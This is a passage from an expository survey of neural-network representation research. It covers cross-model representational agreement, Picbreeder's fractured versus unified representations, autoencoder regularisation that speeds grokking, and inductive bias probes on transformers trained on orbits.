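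Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and repeating the whole search for the best match. The corrected score is

(real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

where only 5%, say, of the shuffled scores exceed the threshold. A real score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. For a measure that compares the overall layout of all the examples, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree about which examples are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. This matters for the theory because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the idealised argument predicts that the distances should agree too.

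Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pairs. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test had not become impossible to pass. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model but a caption about the same make for the language model, so their lists no longer match.

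The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of examples instead of the nearest ten. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test and the one by Gröger and colleagues both measured agreement at this coarse level. Longer captions raised the score, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Among those stronger than the models in the original study, the trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a raw score reflects both agreement about the scene and the language model's sensitivity to details of the caption, so a model could score higher just by reacting less to the wording.

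Vision and language models seem to share broad categories, which is still remarkable for networks trained on such different data. But agreement between networks does not show that their representations are good. Work by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples suggests that different image classifiers tend to learn the same fragile pixel patterns, which would raise their similarity scores. To judge quality, researchers need an example of a good representation for comparison.

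### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues found such examples in Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008 and let people breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The computer made 15 new pictures by randomly altering the networks that generated the chosen ones. Over many generations, often building on each other's work, people turned abstract shapes into pictures of skulls, butterflies and apples.

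Each picture comes from its own small network. The network takes in a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Each unit inside the network also has one activation per pixel, so researchers can draw a unit's activations as a picture too and see how the final image builds up from layer to layer.

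The units use various functions, including sines and bell curves, which make some patterns easy to produce. For example, a unit that computes exp(−x²) outputs 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so its picture is symmetric. If later units receive x only through this unit, their pictures are symmetric too.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that generates an image of a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network, without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two skulls look identical, but the images formed by the networks' internal units are very different.

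In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight made the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another made the skull wink, but the image was still a skull. In the trained network, every change distorted the image in a meaningless way. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and also released the full set.

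They call the trained network's structure a **fractured entangled representation** (FER). It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately, although one shared computation would work for both. It is entangled because changing one part of the image also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a **unified factored representation** (UFR), in which the network represents the symmetry once and represents the mouth separately from the eyes. The Picbreeder network that draws the skull comes close to this ideal.

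Networks made only of ReLU units were also fractured, so the result does not depend on the unusual activation functions. Changing many weights together in random directions gave the same contrast, so the result does not seem to come from looking at single units when the real features are combinations of them. The contrast also appeared for two other Picbreeder images, including the butterfly.

This is convincing evidence that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence that the structure affects generalisation, because the training data contained every pixel, so there were no new inputs to test. The weight changes show how easily each network could turn into one that draws a related picture. Picbreeder also had an advantage on this test. Its users saw the results of random changes to a network and picked the ones they liked, so networks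 that changed in sensible ways presumably left more descendants, whereas gradient descent on a fixed picture does not reward this.

### What made the Picbreeder networks different?

Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of them causes the difference in internal structure. Its networks started small and grew, and people chose the pictures without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues stress the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were first symmetric, then had a face, and later looked like a skull. They cite an earlier experiment that used the same kind of evolution but made a finished Picbreeder image the target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

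*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder that replaces the people with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. The human collection was more varied and refined than the models' usual output. People also made bigger leaps between subjects. One human-bred car descended from a face, an eye and a frog, while the models reached theirs through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities brought the variety of their pictures close to the human level, but 10–20% of these pictures were noisy patterns. The study measured the pictures but not the networks' internal structure. Repeating the weight changes on the models' networks would help show whether the human choices affected that structure.

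A network's pattern of connections also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a Picbreeder network's connections, gave them new random weights and trained the network by gradient descent. Some symmetric features appeared, but only with the right settings. The researchers then tried to find good connections without evolution. They trained a fully connected network, removed units whose activation pictures were nearly the same as another unit's in the same layer, retrained the network and repeated the process. In one case, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features.

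To score the networks, they altered each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the object:

score = (weights that passed) / (all non-zero weights)

Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0, while the new method consistently scored above 0 with the same number of weights left. The score therefore depends on which connections remain, not just how many. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly when the network had more or fewer. More complex pictures tended to need more layers.

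Do and colleagues also argue that, as a network gets wider, orderly solutions make up a shrinking share of all the solutions that fit the data. Huh and colleagues expect size to have the opposite effect, because they think larger networks are more biased towards simple solutions. Counting solutions cannot settle the disagreement, because training does not pick among them at random. Do and colleagues give separate arguments for why training might favour the orderly ones. Their experiments cover only small networks of one basic type. The score is also imperfect, because a weight with no effect on the picture would pass.

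### From one picture to a large model

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that their finding extends to large models. The skull image shows the network's output for every possible input, so in their analogy it corresponds to everything a language model can do. A large model could likewise behave well on almost every input while relying on a patchwork internal structure.

Their behavioural evidence comes from skills that models can apply in one setting but not in another. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. It could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

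These examples are suggestive but weak evidence, because each was tried only a few times and the tasks differ in other ways. For instance, replacing only some words in a sentence can make it ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise when replacing numbers. GPT-4 had also already stopped making the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training coverage could hide a fractured representation without repairing it, as in the skull example. That is possible, but it means correct behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from inside the models.

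The evidence about networks' internal structure is mixed. Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, has a simple internal map of the board. But Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that it updates this map with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. A network can evidently compute a simple representation in a complicated way. Researchers have also found smooth, regular structures for counting, colours and days of the week in language models. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and sparsely covered ones in a fractured way.

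The main uncertainty is whether more varied data would unify a fractured representation. Representing symmetry does little to help a network draw one skull, because storing both sides works equally well. It might be much more efficient to represent symmetry once if the network had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it. Redhardt and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since their networks handled new combinations of reusable modules after training on enough different ones. Results from Do and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the orderly features disappeared when they trained one network to draw three different pictures. However, three unrelated pictures have little structure in common, so this is weak evidence about training on thousands of similar ones.

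Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce and a model must extend general principles. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this prediction, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers. The models involved may still have fractured representations, since a model that searches widely can discard its failed attempts.

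### Training a network to be orderly

If fractured representations do harm, making them more orderly should help a network learn. Sheppard and colleagues tested this with a second network, which they call a unified factored organiser (UFO). It is an autoencoder, meaning that it compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is a set of activations from the main network, which trains on a combined loss:

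total loss = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error

Activations with a simple pattern are easier to compress, so the second term rewards regularity. The constant λ sets the term's weight. The researchers first rescale the activations to a standard size, because otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking them.

The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce the messy ones, which would remove the pressure on the main network to tidy them up. (The sparse autoencoders described earlier usually analyse a network after training, whereas this one changes how the network learns.)

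Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. In successful runs, the units' pictures were visibly more symmetric than with ordinary training, although the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. The improvement varied with the random starting weights.

They next studied division modulo 97, the problem on which networks can take a very long time to generalise after memorising. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted the steps until accuracy on the other half reached 99%. All the networks in the table also had weight decay, the usual method of keeping weights small. The autoencoders acted on attention weights, which determine how much the transformer draws on each position in the input.

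| Added to weight decay | Median steps to 99% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 |
| Autoencoder for each connection across problems | 8,000 |
| The same, trained on all activations | 38,000 |
| Autoencoder for each layer, one problem at a time | 13,000 |
| The same, trained on all activations | 41,000 |
| The same, with random weights that never change | 33,000 |

The best version needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Part of the benefit seems to come from compression in general, because even an untrained autoencoder cut the number of steps by two thirds in one of the two designs. In the other design, an untrained autoencoder prevented seven of eight networks from reaching 99% within the 150,000-step limit.

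The speed-up in practice is smaller than the reduction in steps, because each step also includes running and training the autoencoder. The researchers tuned the autoencoders by trial and error but used only one strength of weight decay, chosen partly because networks trained with it reliably learn the task in about 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap.

Like the sums in the earlier grokking experiments, the held-out problems contain only numbers seen in training, so they do not test performance outside the training distribution. Because the networks without an autoencoder eventually solved them too, the result is evidence of faster learning. To show better generalisation, the researchers could leave one number out of most of the training problems, or adapt the finished networks to a related operation and compare how many examples each needs. They have so far tried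 the method only on small networks with few possible inputs.

### Adapting a network to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduce a method they call an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network on one task, fine-tune it on small datasets for new tasks that follow from the same underlying laws, and check whether it extends the new data as those laws would predict.

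In one study, researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, but they did not recover Newton's law. They also got different formulas for different samples of solar systems, so the network had not applied any single law of force.

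They found a possible reason in networks trained to predict legal moves in Othello, which tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal next. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for telling boards apart only as far as this helps it do so.

However, the orbit result has a less damaging interpretation. A planet whose neighbours barely affect it follows an ellipse, and Kepler described such orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. A network that represents the ellipse well has learned something general about orbits, even if it does not represent the force. Fine-tuning is also an indirect test, because a network may contain useful information that it does not learn to use from a small dataset.

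In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict positions as continuous quantities, and added noise to the past positions it received to make it more robust to its own errors. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the Newtonian force instead. An ellipse is hard to identify from a few neighbouring points, but a planet's current position and velocity are enough to compute where the force will take it next. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable for transformers, although Liu, Sanborn and colleagues already knew which law they wanted the network to learn.
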